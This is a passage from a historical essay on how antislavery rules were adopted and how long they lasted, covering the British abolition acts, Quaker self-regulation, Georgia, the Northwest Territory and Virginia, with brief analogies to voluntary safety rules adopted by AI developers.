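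The French Revolution and the war that began in 1793 then made any reform look dangerous. The government banned meetings of more than fifty people, suppressed most reform societies and arrested their leaders. Kaufmann and Pape argue that abolition suffered less than other causes because the government left religious organisations alone and the losses from abolition would fall mainly overseas. But people now associated abolition with France. A pamphlet in late 1792 accused Wilberforce and Clarkson of being Jacobins, as the French radicals were known, and France's 1794 decree against slavery strengthened the association.

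William Pitt let Wilberforce introduce one bill after another and voted for them, but he never made abolition government policy. In 1804 a bill passed the Commons by 69 votes to 36 but failed in the Lords, according to Discovering Bristol. (Kaufmann and Pape wrongly list it among the defeats in the Commons.) The 1805 bill failed in the Commons.

### A new government and a wartime measure

Pitt's death in January 1806 brought in a coalition, the Ministry of All the Talents. Lord Grenville led it and Fox's Whigs dominated it, so the Saints at last had a government determined to pass abolition. The war had also begun to help them. Napoleon had restored slavery, which let Britons oppose slavery as patriots, and the victory at Trafalgar in October 1805 had weakened the naval case for the trade. Grenville told the Lords that no other country could take over the business without Britain's permission,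 but later events proved him wrong.

Ministers began with the part of the trade that was hardest to defend in wartime. An order of August 1805 had already restricted the supply of slaves to colonies captured from the enemy. According to its full title (Royal Museums Greenwich collection), the Act of 1806 reinforced that order and banned British subjects from supplying slaves to any foreign colony. Grenville argued that Britain should not provide labour to enemy planters who would then undersell British ones.

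Accounts differ on whether this wartime argument deceived anyone. UK Parliament credits Wilberforce and his colleagues with cleverly pretending to ignore the bill, so that its opponents understood it only at the third reading. Kaufmann and Pape call the argument a thin pretence that fooled no one. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, supports Kaufmann and Pape, at least for the Lords. When Grenville moved the second reading on 7 May, he openly called the slave trade cruel and unjust and said it ought to end.

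Nine days later the Duke of Clarence, a son of the king, objected that the bill was part of a plan for general abolition. Lord Westmorland, according to Hansard, traced that idea to "atheists, enthusiasts, jacobins". Grenville answered the charge of "abolition in disguise" by saying he would welcome the abolition but not the disguise. The Lords passed the bill by 43 votes to 18.

The wartime argument still gave peers who were not abolitionists a reason to support the bill. Lord Darnley backed it as merely a regulation about enemy colonies, and even Westmorland accepted the ban on supplying captured colonies. The bill also divided the West India interest. Slave merchants stood to lose customers, but established British planters would gain if their foreign competitors ran short of labour. Lord Holland said every planter he had spoken to was in favour. Morgan adds that planters in the older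 islands, who needed few new captives, could expect a limit on supply to raise the value of the slaves they already held.

To show what was at stake, Clarence told the Lords that British islands re-exported more than 22,000 of about 38,000 slaves (about 58 per cent) to foreign colonies. Higher estimates of the Act's effect may also include the trade to conquered islands, as Morgan's does.

With so much of the trade gone, abolishing the rest looked like a smaller step. In June 1806 Fox asked the Commons to resolve in favour of total abolition. In the speech, which African Business' *Slavery* (2011) reprints, he reproached MPs for doing nothing to finish what they had promised in 1792. He died that September. James Stephen, an abolitionist lawyer, advised that a complete ban could pass if ministers fully committed themselves, according to the BBC. An election in November strengthened the government.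 When the Commons debated the ban on 23 February 1807, the minister opening for the government called what was left "only a remnant of the trade", according to Hansard. It used perhaps an eightieth of the capital in Britain's export business. He also observed that opponents had stopped defending the trade in principle and now argued only about policy and fairness to the people who would lose money.

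### The saintly logroll

In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes, and each side supports the other's favourite measure. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the Saints could not bargain in this way. Religious conviction kept them from conceding anything on slavery, and they agreed with each other on little else. A party that adopted their cause could not count on their votes for its own measures. It could only hope to look better for having supported them. Kaufmann and Pape call this lopsided bargain a "saintly logroll", and they think it depends on three conditions:

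1. **An insecure ruling group.** Leaders who are afraid of losing power will pay more for support.
2. **Legitimacy to be gained from the cause.** Adopting it helps most when it is popular, answers some criticism of the rulers and leaves the balance of power at home undisturbed.
3. **A minority that can work with more than one main party.** If the minority can only ever support one side, neither side has to compete for it.

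Their example of a movement that fails the third condition is American opponents of abortion, who have the numbers and the commitment but are mostly confined to one end of politics.

The vote of 1807 fits the second and third conditions well. There were Saints in both parties. The Tories, the conservative party that governed almost continuously from 1784 to 1830, could use abolition to show they listened to the public. Abolition was also easier to concede than a wider franchise or equal rights for Catholics, which the king opposed. The Whigs, also aristocrats but friendlier to reform, got the part of their programme that met the least resistance.

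The first condition fits the timing less well. Britain's rulers were most frightened in the 1790s, when they blocked reform, and by 1806 the threat of revolution had receded. Kaufmann and Pape reply that years of repression had left the governing class in greater need of public approval. That is plausible, but it implies that either too much or too little fear can prevent a concession, and they do not specify how much is enough. A simpler explanation is that Pitt died and ministers who already wanted abolition replaced him. They may also have hoped that abolition would keep them in office, but their government fell within weeks over Catholic rights.

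### Pledges and votes after 1832

The government's insecurity is much clearer in the events that led to emancipation. An economic depression began in 1829, and two poor harvests followed. Riots, two general elections and widespread fear of revolution preceded the Reform Act of June 1832, which gave the vote to many middle-class Dissenters. By then the antislavery movement had about 1,300 local societies, and Dissenters had taken over its administration.

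These societies asked election candidates to promise to vote for emancipation. In 1832 an antislavery journal, *The Tourist*, published a national list of candidates who had pledged and those it considered "irredeemable". Voters elected between 140 and 200 of the pledged candidates. That was at least four times the thirty Saints of earlier years, but less than a third of the 658 seats in the Commons.

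The new Parliament was still slow to act. In April 1833 Lord Althorp, the Whig leader in the Commons, set a date for a government bill only after Buxton threatened to introduce his own motion. The following month campaigners delivered the 5,020 petitions, with almost twice as many signatures as Britain had voters, and more than three hundred delegates marched to Downing Street. Parliament passed the Act that summer. The same methods worked again in 1838. A motion for an immediate end to apprenticeship received 215 of 484 votes, although the leaders of both parties opposed it, and the government gave in after another round of petitions.

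Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaigners' influence in the decades that followed mainly by electoral arithmetic. They estimate that Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters after the Reform Act. By their count, the two main parties were between 4 and 16 percentage points apart from 1835 into the 1850s. A voter who changes party alters that gap by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, while a voter who stays at home alters it by one. Closing a gap of *g* points therefore takes a share *g*/42 of Dissenting voters if they change party, or *g*/21 if they abstain.

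| Gap between the parties | Dissenters who would have to change party | Dissenters who would have to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10% | 19% |
| 16 points | 38% | 76% |

In the closest elections, one Dissenter in ten could have wiped out the leading party's advantage by changing sides, but in the least close, nearly four in ten would have had to switch, which is a lot to expect of any group.

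The calculation also assumes that Dissenters were willing to switch parties. Where historians can identify their votes in 1830 and 1832, Dissenters favoured the Whigs by margins from 70–30 to 97–3, and a party has little reason to fear losing voters that loyal. The Wesleyan Methodists were a more credible threat. They made up just over 8 per cent of the electorate and leaned conservative on most questions, but in the early 1830s they voted mainly on slavery. *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (Voluntary Action History Society, 2013) describes how antislavery opinion stayed influential after emancipation but split once it no longer had a clear common agenda. Each constituency also chose its own MPs, many without a contest, so national vote shares did not decide who governed.

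An episode in 1841 is better evidence that both parties competed for antislavery support. The Whig government proposed to remove the duties that kept out foreign sugar, most of it grown by slaves. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took the abolitionists' side, 33 Whig MPs deserted, and the government fell. Anyone applying the model to AI politics would look for rival parties that both wanted safety campaigners' support, as well as a majority in favour of regulation.

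### Religious motives and public opinion

Kaufmann and Pape conclude that Dissenters cared so much about slavery for largely domestic and religious reasons. Disapproval of slavery had long led to little action, so sympathy for Africans cannot have been enough. Dissenters also had their own grievances, because English law made them pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its churches, and kept them out of the universities. They saw the Church, the aristocracy and the planters as parts of one corrupt system. The planters' attacks on missionaries and the Church's ownership of two slave plantations in Barbados seemed to confirm this.

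They also feared that God would punish the nation. In a 1783 pamphlet, Quakers asked whether so great a sin could go unpunished, and in 1807 James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the causes of God's anger. Such beliefs made the cost of abolition easier to accept. People who think their own country is corrupt will care more about reforming it than about its wealth, and they will see a sacrifice abroad as good for the country itself.

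Kaufmann and Pape's evidence for this comes mostly from preachers, pamphleteers and politicians, who may have chosen the arguments they thought would persuade. The people who signed petitions could have had other reasons. The Sheffield cutlers, for instance, objected that the slave trade was inhumane.

Drescher gives more credit to the wider public, whose mobilisation he thinks forced the government to act in 1807. The two explanations overlap, because politicians gain legitimacy only from a cause that many people support, but they differ over who those people were and how much they achieved.

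Kaufmann and Pape's own figures suggest that Drescher is right about the first campaign. The three largest Dissenting denominations included only about 3.5 per cent of adults as late as 1807, while the number of signatures on the 1791–92 petitions equalled nearly 20 per cent of adult men. Even if every man in those denominations had signed, they would have supplied less than a fifth of the signatures. Quakers, Unitarians and people who attended chapel without joining would raise that share, but probably not to a majority. The movement later became more Dissenting. Before 1826, Dissenting congregations openly sponsored fewer than 5 per cent of antislavery petitions, compared with 70 per cent in 1830–31. Part of that increase may only reflect congregations no longer hiding their role.

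The timing supports Kaufmann and Pape. Petitioners flooded Parliament in 1792, but the trade continued for another fifteen years. The London committee sent Clarkson round the country in 1805 to prepare a second petition campaign, but this campaign produced nothing on the scale of 1792 before Parliament banned the trade. Mass support was therefore not enough without a willing government. Morgan suggests that a referendum might have ended the trade as early as 1788, but Britain held no referendum, and the few people who could vote for MPs did not decide which measures ministers adopted.

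Morgan also disputes the idea that abolition was a "parochial British affair". He notes that Danes, Americans, Haitians and Britons knew what the others were doing and responded to it. Kaufmann and Pape show only that foreign campaigners seldom helped British ones win votes in Parliament. Events abroad, such as the French Revolution, Napoleon's restoration of slavery and the slave revolts in the Caribbean, still affected those votes.

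Public opinion had nevertheless changed what a willing government could do. By 1807 the trade's defenders no longer tried to justify it morally, so Grenville's ministers only had to win the argument about money and security. In 1833 the campaigners had both mass petitions and a receptive government, and the Act passed within months of the new Parliament's first meeting.

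## Antislavery rules adopted early: Quakers, Georgia, the Northwest Territory and Virginia

The closest parallels to safety rules that AI developers adopt before the rules become expensive come from North America rather than Britain. People there restricted slavery voluntarily, or before it was very profitable where they lived. Quakers around Philadelphia forbade one another to own slaves, the founders of Georgia kept slavery out of their new colony, and Congress banned it north of the Ohio River. Virginia is a less close parallel because slavery there was old and widespread. But in 1782, when many planters were switching from tobacco to wheat and needed fewer workers, its legislature made it easy for owners to free their slaves. Cotton later made slaves in Virginia more valuable.

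### How Quaker slave owners held off a ban

The Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey governed themselves through a hierarchy of meetings. Monthly meetings dealt with the conduct of local members, and representatives gathered once a year in the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting to set rules for all members. The Yearly Meeting adopted a rule without a vote, when those present generally agreed that it reflected God's will, so a determined minority could block a change.

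This frustrated opponents of slavery for decades. Soderlund (1985), in *Quakers and Slavery*, traces their protests to 1688, when four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, objected to the slave trade and the Yearly Meeting declined to consider their paper. In 1696 the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of slaves, but set no penalty. Quakers in Chester asked for a firmer rule in 1711, 1715 and 1716. After the last request, the Yearly Meeting warned against buying newly imported slaves, but described this as "only caution and not Censure". When Chester tried again in 1729, several local meetings supported it, but one in New Jersey objected and the proposal failed.

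In the 1730s most of the people who guided the Yearly Meeting were wealthy, and many owned slaves. They also controlled what Quakers could print. According to *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), a committee reviewed manuscripts from 1718 onwards for anything likely to cause contention, and by the 1740s at least five of its seven members were slave owners. Quakers therefore had censors for a generation, although Brown thinks they changed more easily than other churches partly because they had no hierarchy to decide what members could say. He also credits their lack of fixed doctrine, and he is right that they had none.

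Benjamin Lay attacked slave owners openly. At the Yearly Meeting of 1738 he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red juice, splashing the people sitting nearby. The meeting publicly disclaimed him and his writings. John Woolman, from New Jersey, worked within the Quaker meetings. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but told his employer and the buyer that he thought slaveholding inconsistent with Christianity. He drafted an essay against slavery in 1746 and published it with the overseers' approval in 1754. He also spent years visiting owners at home, where he insisted on paying for any work their slaves did for him. Soderlund considers Lay the wrong man for 1738 and thinks Woolman suited the 1750s, but she also thinks Lay probably encouraged later opponents of slavery.

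By then the leadership had changed. MacAskill, quoted in *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)* (2024), gives estimates that 70 per cent of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves in 1681–1705 and only 10 per cent in 1754–80. Some owners may have changed their minds, but Soderlund describes opponents of slavery taking control early in the 1750s, which suggests that people without slaves replacing owners explains at least part of the fall. Opinion had also shifted among Quakers outside the leadership. Soderlund (2023), in *John Woolman's Intersecting Testimonies against Enslavement, Colonialism and the Rum Trade*, shows that Woolman built on earlier criticism of slavery by Quakers in the region. In his township, four of the six slave owners who died in the 1740s freed at least one person.

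Slavery was also less important to Pennsylvania than to the colonies further south. Tully (1973), in *Slaveholding in Colonial Pennsylvania*, argues that many colonists saw slaves as an expensive and risky purchase. From the 1720s to the 1750s they could instead hire labourers or buy the time of indentured servants, who were immigrants working for a fixed number of years to pay for their passage.

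### From exclusion to expulsion

The Seven Years' War made slaves harder to do without, because the army enlisted indentured servants and few new ones arrived. *The Act of Manumission*, a student essay by Sottile, quotes the Philadelphia merchant Thomas Willing, who concluded that "we must make more general use of slaves". The Yearly Meeting tightened its rules in 1758, during this shortage. The war also gave Quakers a religious reason to act. They took it as a judgment from God and were grateful that, as far as they had heard, none of their own members had been killed or captured.

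The 1758 decision barred members who bought, sold or imported slaves from sitting in business meetings, doing work for the Society or contributing to its fund for the poor. Owners who did not trade faced no penalty, but the meeting urged them to free their slaves and sent Woolman and three others to persuade them. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) credits the breakthrough to one man's "troubled conscience". The ownership figures suggest that his audience also had less to lose than its predecessors.

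The visits went on for years, and from 1767 local meetings regularly reported the results. By 1774 the Yearly Meeting had nearly ended slave trading among its members, and it made any further purchase, sale or gift of a slave grounds for expulsion, which Quakers called disownment. In 1776 it extended the penalty to owners who refused to free the people they held, but local meetings disowned nobody for slaveholding until 1778. Haverford College's *Manumitted* (2021) explains that a disowned person lost membership, could not hold certain positions and suffered social stigma, but could still come to worship.

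Losing membership was a serious penalty, even for people with valuable property to give up. Quakers could also lose their membership for marrying an outsider, so most members' families, friends and business partners were Quakers too. Another reason the penalty worked on the leaders, Sottile suggests, is that the meeting was the last place where they had influence. Quaker politicians had given up their seats in the Pennsylvania Assembly when the war began, because they could not support military action. Sottile finds that wealthy Quakers freed their slaves sooner than craftsmen did. Craftsmen had less standing to protect, and one extra worker could decide whether a small workshop made money. Her conclusion about craftsmen is tentative, because the wills she uses do not record religion.

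Freeing a slave could also be expensive. A New Jersey law of 1713–14 required an owner to post a £200 bond, compared with £30 in Pennsylvania, so that the public would not have to support a freed person who became poor. Some Quakers found cheaper ways to obey. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* reports that many sold their slaves as antislavery opinion grew, and that others promised freedom only after more years of work or at the owner's death. The rule therefore did more to end Quaker slaveholding than to free the people Quakers had enslaved. Black resistance in Quaker households also helped end Quaker slaveholding, according to Annapolis Friends Meeting (2023).

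Brown calls the rule a purity test. Giving up slaves reinforced what it meant to be a Quaker, so members gained something in return for their loss. Owners who would not comply left or lost their membership, so anyone who later wanted to restore slaveholding would have needed the agreement of people who had already freed their own slaves. The need for consensus had protected owners for half a century, but it now made the ban hard to reverse.

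In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown said he knew of no record of a slaveholding society that had simply decided to give up slavery. The Quakers perhaps come closest, but they were a religious minority within such a society, and their ban came 88 years after the Germantown protest.

The law made it harder for Quakers further south to free their slaves. North Carolina's yearly meeting also made slaveholding an offence in 1776, but if Quakers freed people without a court's approval, state law let officials seize and resell them. From 1808 the meeting took legal ownership of its members' slaves so that the slaves could live almost as free people. Many Carolina Quakers eventually moved to Ohio and Indiana, where Congress had banned slavery.

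### The New York Manumission Society

In 1785 a group of prominent New Yorkers, including John Jay and Alexander Hamilton, founded a society to promote manumission, the freeing of slaves by their owners. More than half of the members owned slaves themselves, mostly a few household servants each. This embarrassed the society, which set up a committee under Hamilton to address the problem.

Accounts of the committee's plan differ. According to Hamilton's biographer Ron Chernow, as cited in It's Hamiltime's *Hamilton's Views on Race and Slavery* (2013), members would have had to free some of their slaves at once and younger ones within five years. Another version gave owners longer and let them keep the youngest slaves until age 35. In both versions, the members rejected the plan. The New-York Historical Society's *New York Manumission Society Records, 1785-1849* names Jay and Rufus King among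 the members who still held people in slavery while the society campaigned against it.

Members of the New York Manumission Society had strong antislavery convictions, and the society gave legal help to Black New Yorkers, but its members had no reason to fear expulsion. A member who left lost a committee seat and some companionship, whereas a disowned Quaker lost his place in the community he had grown up in. The society also depended on its members' names and donations. If it had expelled slaveholders in its first year, it would have lost more than half its members.

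Its members did accept a rule that bound everyone. In 1799, with the society's support, New York's legislature passed a law for gradual emancipation, and Jay signed it as governor. It freed only children born after 4 July of that year, who had to work for their mothers' owners until they were 25 or 28. Owners kept the slaves they already had, so the law required a much smaller sacrifice than Hamilton's plan. Because it applied to every owner, accepting it did not put anyone at a disadvantage to his neighbours.

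### Georgia

James Oglethorpe and the other trustees of Georgia received their charter in 1732 and founded Savannah the next year. They intended the colony for poor but hard-working Britons and Protestant refugees, who would own small farms and work the land themselves. A law that took effect in 1735 prohibited the import and use of Black slaves.

The trustees' reasons were mostly practical. Georgia lay between South Carolina and Spanish Florida, where the authorities offered freedom to slaves who escaped from British territory. Armed white farmers could defend the border, but slaves on plantations would have been an enemy inside the colony. The trustees also thought that slavery would make white settlers idle and let rich planters buy out the small farms. The Stono rebellion of 1739, in which slaves in South Carolina marched towards Florida, seemed to confirm the military argument.

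South Carolina's use of slaves made the ban costly for Georgia's settlers. Slaves outnumbered whites in South Carolina, and their work in the rice fields had made the planters rich. The settlers could see this wealth across the Savannah River. In December 1738 more than a hundred of them petitioned the trustees for slaves and for full ownership of their land. They wrote that timber was the only thing they could export, and that settlers twenty miles away, who had slaves, could load a ship with it for half the price.

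Two groups defended the ban. Highland Scots at Darien, who lived closest to the Spanish, petitioned in January 1739 to keep slaves out. They warned of runaways and invasion, but they also called it "shocking to human nature" to condemn any race to perpetual slavery. German-speaking refugees from Salzburg at Ebenezer also petitioned, saying they could grow rice without slaves. Both groups were small and depended on the trustees for supplies or protection. Oglethorpe had encouraged the Highlanders, so it is unclear whether they would have petitioned without him.

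The settlers who wanted slaves then took their campaign to London. Thomas Stephens, the son of the trustees' secretary in Georgia, presented their complaints to Parliament, which paid most of the colony's expenses. The House of Commons rejected his charges in 1742 and made him kneel to receive a reprimand. But that summer Oglethorpe's troops defeated a Spanish invasion. The victory weakened the best argument for the ban, and in 1743 Oglethorpe went back to England for good.

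Settlers increasingly ignored the law. Some hired slaves from Carolina owners on leases so long they amounted to purchases, and local officials did little to stop them. George Whitefield, the most famous evangelist of the day, bought a plantation in South Carolina to support his orphanage near Savannah and urged the trustees to allow slavery in Georgia. Even the Salzburgers' pastor, who had opposed slavery for years, stopped resisting. In 1750 the trustees asked for the ban to be repealed, and slavery became legal on 1 January 1751. They attached conditions, including a minimum number of white men on each plantation, but could not enforce these because they gave up the colony in 1752. Georgia had fewer than 500 slaves in 1750 and about 18,000 by 1775.

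The trustees could not own land in Georgia or profit from it, so self-interest did not distort their judgment of slavery, but this also meant that banning it cost them nothing. The settlers bore the whole cost and had no say in the rule. The trustees held out against them for fifteen years but never persuaded most of them that doing without slaves was in their interest.

### The Northwest Territory

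In July 1787 Congress adopted an ordinance to govern the land north of the Ohio River that later became Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan, Wisconsin and part of Minnesota. Its sixth article allowed "neither slavery nor involuntary servitude" in the territory, except as punishment for a crime. Three years earlier Congress had narrowly failed to pass Thomas Jefferson's proposal to ban slavery after 1800 in all the western territories, including those south of the river.

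Southern delegates supported the narrower ban. One of them, William Grayson of Virginia, explained in a letter that they wanted to stop people north of the Ohio from growing tobacco and indigo in competition with the South. As with Britain's Act of 1806, some people voted for an antislavery measure because they expected it to hurt a competitor.

Congress provided no penalty for breaking the ban and no officials to enforce it. French settlers in the territory already owned slaves, and the governor, Arthur St Clair, decided that the ban applied only to new arrivals. Migrants from Virginia and Kentucky wanted to bring slaves too. In 1802 a convention called by William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, asked Congress to suspend the ban for ten years. A committee under John Randolph, a Virginia slaveholder, called the idea "highly dangerous and inexpedient". Congress took no action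 on the similar petitions that followed.

Indiana's legislators therefore passed a law in 1805 to get around the ban. An owner could bring in a slave over fifteen and have that person sign an indenture, a contract to work for a set number of years. The law set no maximum term, and some contracts ran for 99 years. The owner could take a slave who refused to sign back to a slave state within sixty days, so consent meant little. Younger slaves had to serve until age 35 if male and 32 if female. Illinois kept these arrangements when it separated from Indiana in 1809. Indiana's voters soon elected opponents of slavery, who repealed the law in 1810.

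When Illinois became a state in 1818, its constitution banned the future introduction of slavery but left existing indentures in force. It also let employers at the salt works near Shawneetown bring in slaves until 1825. A financial panic in 1819 left many settlers in debt, and they watched well-off migrants pass through with their slaves on the way to Missouri, where slavery was legal. Many people in Illinois thought the ban was sending wealth to Missouri.

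The conflict peaked after Edward Coles became governor in 1822. He won with about a third of the vote because the supporters of slavery had split theirs. Coles was a Virginian who had freed his slaves on the journey to Illinois. When he asked the legislature to end what remained of slavery there, his opponents proposed a convention that could rewrite the constitution to legalise slavery. They needed two-thirds of each house, and got that in the lower house only by expelling a member and seating his rival. The voters then had to approve the convention.

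The campaign lasted eighteen months. Coles spent his salary on it, and Baptist and Methodist preachers organised local societies against the convention. In August 1824 the voters rejected it by 6,640 votes to 4,972, or about 57 per cent to 43. Many of them had moved from the South because they did not want to compete with slave owners for land and work. Illinois still denied Black residents the vote, and it later banned Black people from settling there. Some Illinoisans held people in bondage for another twenty years, until the state's supreme court and a new constitution ended the practice in the 1840s.

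Even so, a poorly enforced ban seems to have made a large difference. The 1820 census counted 917 slaves among about 55,000 people in Illinois, less than 2 per cent of the population. Across the Mississippi in Missouri, which had no ban, it counted about 10,000 among 67,000, or 15 per cent. The census may have missed some people held under indentures in Illinois, and Missouri had better land for plantation crops in places. But slave owners had good reason to choose Missouri, where their property was secure, and farmers who disliked slavery had good reason to choose Illinois. The ban had therefore helped determine who lived in Illinois by the time its residents could change it.

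### Virginia

From 1723 a Virginian who wanted to free a slave needed the approval of the governor and his council, who granted it only for exceptional service. Quakers and Methodists petitioned for a change, and in May 1782 the legislature allowed owners to free slaves by will or deed. Owners remained responsible for supporting freed people who were very young, old or sick. The law let owners follow an antislavery rule, but it did not prohibit slaveholding or otherwise change slavery.

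Several thousand owners and heirs used Virginia's 1782 manumission law. In 1791 the planter Robert Carter III began to free more than 450 people, and George Washington's will of 1799 provided for freeing the 123 slaves he owned himself. Virginia probably had fewer than 3,000 free Black residents in 1782. The census counted nearly 13,000 in 1790, about 20,000 in 1800 and more than 30,000 in 1810, a total that includes children born free. The number of slaves in the state also rose, by about 100,000 between 1790 and 1810, and only 7 per cent of Black Virginians were free in 1810.

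Opponents organised quickly. In 1784 and 1785 more than 1,200 people signed petitions against emancipation, and many wanted the legislature to repeal the law of 1782. In December 1784 the new Methodist Church in America ordered its members to free their slaves on a fixed timetable, with extra time for Virginians, and threatened to expel those who refused. Slaveholders protested so strongly that the church suspended the rule within six months. The Quakers had used the same penalty, but the Methodists announced their rule without decades of visits to prepare members for it. They were also a young church competing for converts in the South, and many of the people they threatened to expel could join the Baptists instead.

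The cotton boom then made it more expensive for owners to free their slaves. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794, and American cotton production grew from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to more than 70,000 in 1800 and nearly 180,000 in 1810. Congress banned slave imports from 1808, so planters in Georgia and the new lands to the west had to buy workers from older states such as Virginia. An owner there who had too many workers for his wheat fields could now sell them south, and he gave up that sale if he freed a healthy adult.

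In January 1806 the legislature required anyone freed from then on to leave Virginia within twelve months or face being sold back into slavery. Some members had wanted to end private manumission completely. Within about a year Maryland, Kentucky and Delaware had restricted the entry of free Black people, so people freed in Virginia had fewer places to go. A husband might have to choose between his freedom and staying with a wife whose owner would not release her. From 1816 county courts could let individuals stay, but only for extraordinary merit. Owners could still free their slaves, and some did, but Coles and others who wanted to free large numbers took them out of the state.

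Fear of revolt seems to explain this reversal better than cotton does. In 1800 an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel had planned a revolt near Richmond, and white Virginians had also followed the news from Haiti. They feared that free Black people would help the next rebels, and legislators in 1806 talked more about that danger than about cotton. Slave prices rose most steeply after 1815, once the wars in Europe had ended and planters were moving into Alabama and Mississippi. Cotton better explains why later legislatures kept the restriction and why fewer owners wanted to test it.

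### Four features compared

These cases differ in how people enforced the rule, who could change it, what neighbouring competitors were doing, and whether a group that benefited from the rule had formed before the cost of following it rose. The table also includes the New York society to show what happened to a rule with no penalty.

| Case | Enforcement | Who could change the rule | Nearby competitors | Group that gained from it | Result |
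|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Quakers | Visits, loss of office, then expulsion | The Yearly Meeting, by general agreement | Non-Quaker slave owners in the same towns | Reformers who already led the meeting | Lasted |
| New York society | None | The members | Other slave owners in the city | None among the members | Rejected at the start |
| Georgia | Legal penalties, largely ignored by the late 1740s | A few trustees in London | South Carolina's planters | Two small communities that relied on the trustees | Repealed after about fifteen years |
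| Northwest Territory | Almost none | Congress, then voters in each new state | Kentucky and Missouri | Small farmers, a majority by 1824 | Lasted, with long evasion |
| Virginia | None, since the law only gave permission | An ordinary majority of the legislature | Cotton planters who bought slaves | Freed people without a vote, and religious minorities | Restricted after 24 years |

Every group had nearby competitors, so their presence does not explain why some rules lasted and others failed. Enforcement also explains little. It was essential for the Quakers, but the ban north of the Ohio survived with hardly any, and Georgia's ban failed despite legal penalties.

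The other two features fit better. Both rules that lasted were hard to change. A Quaker who wanted to bring back slaveholding needed near-unanimity. Supporters of slavery in Indiana had to persuade Congress to act, and those in Illinois needed two-thirds of the legislature and then a popular vote. They came close enough that an easier procedure might have let them win. In Georgia a handful of discouraged trustees could end the ban, and in Virginia a simple majority was enough. Each lasting rule also had a group with the power to defend it when it was challenged. In Georgia the defenders were too few, and in Virginia the freed people, who had the most to lose, could not vote.

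These two features probably worked together. Illinois's farmers had time to become a majority because Congress had refused to suspend the ban while they were still few.

But Eric Williams would have preferred a simpler explanation, that the rules lasted in Pennsylvania and the Northwest because slavery was useful but not essential there, and gave way in Georgia and Virginia because planters there had the most to gain from it. Nothing in the table rules this out. The best evidence against it is that Illinois and Missouri, neighbouring states with similar climates, had very different numbers of slaves, though their land was not identical. The Methodists' retreat also suggests that profit was not the only factor, because Virginia's Quakers gave up slaveholding in the same decade and under the same laws.

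Five cases are too few to measure anything. If each of the four features is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The cases also influenced each other. Carolina Quakers settled in Indiana, and a Virginian led the campaign in Illinois. But even a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. The Quakers gave up valuable property under a rule they made for themselves, so voluntary rules do not always collapse when they become costly. Georgia shows that adopting a rule before anyone has an interest in breaking it does not guarantee that it will last.

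None of these historians applies the comparison to AI, but it suggests that how early a developer adopts a safety rule may matter less than what happens while the rule is still easy to keep. In Illinois, settlers who wanted the slavery ban arrived during those years. A developer's early rule might likewise attract staff who care about it and customers who build their own procedures around it, and they could object when managers want to drop it. If the managers can rewrite the rule before such people have any power, it is closer to the trustees' ban in Georgia.

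Expulsion is harder to copy because it would require an association of developers whose membership was worth more than the income from a dangerous release, perhaps because insurers or governments would deal only with members. An association that developers could leave without losing anything would be more like the New York Manumission Society, whose members kept their slaves while campaigning against slavery.

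## Why abolition lasted in Britain and was reversed elsewhere

The Quaker ban on slaveholding and the ban north of the Ohio River lasted partly because they were hard to change. Britain's antislavery policy was easier to change, since a simple majority in Parliament could have repealed the Act of 1807 or recalled the patrols in any year. In 1850 a member of the Commons proposed ending the patrols, but they continued. France restored slavery eight years after abolishing it, and in the twentieth century two European governments forced millions of people to work.

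### What kept the patrols going

Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. The Foreign Office set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821, and Kaufmann and Pape argue that antislavery gradually became a routine part of British diplomacy. A few committed abolitionists also worked inside the government, the most important being James Stephen, son of the abolitionist lawyer of the same name. He held senior posts in the Colonial Office until 1847 and drafted the emancipation Act of 1833. Officials like him could keep the policy going between petition campaigns, while anyone who wanted to end it had to win a vote.

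The work also made some of the people who did it more committed to abolition. In Boston Review, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez describes how Joseph Denman, a young naval lieutenant, took charge of a captured slave ship in 1834. A court in Rio de Janeiro refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, so he had to sail it back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. Of about 400 captives, 78 died on the way. Denman later told Parliament what he had seen and led a raid on slave warehouses on the African coast. He was an abolitionist's son, so the voyage may only have deepened what he already believed. Crews also earned prize money for the ships they captured. But in 1849–50 senior admirals were still complaining that the patrols took ships from more important work.

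National prestige gave politicians another reason to continue. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that some leaders thought Britain would lose prestige if it abandoned a cause so closely identified with the country. They add that acting almost alone may have strengthened Britain's resolve. Countries that share a burden tend to argue about who is paying too much, whereas Britons came to take national pride in persisting.

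Kaufmann and Pape give most weight to Dissenting voters, whose numbers exceeded the gap between the parties. But McGregor (2019), in *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865*, finds that public opinion had only a limited effect on Palmerston, the minister who did most to direct the campaign. Palmerston ran the Foreign Office for most of the years between 1830 and 1851 and later became Prime Minister. Drawing on his papers, speeches and dispatches, McGregor attributes Palmerston's zeal to moral duty, humanitarian feeling and a belief that suppression served British interests.

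The policy had support beyond Palmerston. *Whigs, Tories and the British Debate to Suppress Atlantic Slave Trades 1839-1845* recounts that Palmerston, then a Whig, introduced the 1839 bill against Portuguese slave ships, and that the Tory Lord Aberdeen was behind the 1845 bill against Brazilian ones. Voters may therefore help to explain why neither party gave up the campaign, even if they do not explain Palmerston's enthusiasm for it.

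### The vote of 1850

William Hutt, who had chaired two Commons committees on the slave trade, moved on 19 March 1850 that Britain should stop trying to suppress it by force. In his speech, in Hansard's *House Of Commons* report for that day, he quoted heavily from people who had supported the campaign. One was the Duke of Wellington, who had told a European congress in 1822 that fewer people would have died in cruel suffering if no country had ever outlawed the trade. Smugglers who feared detection hid their captives and packed them tightly into ships.

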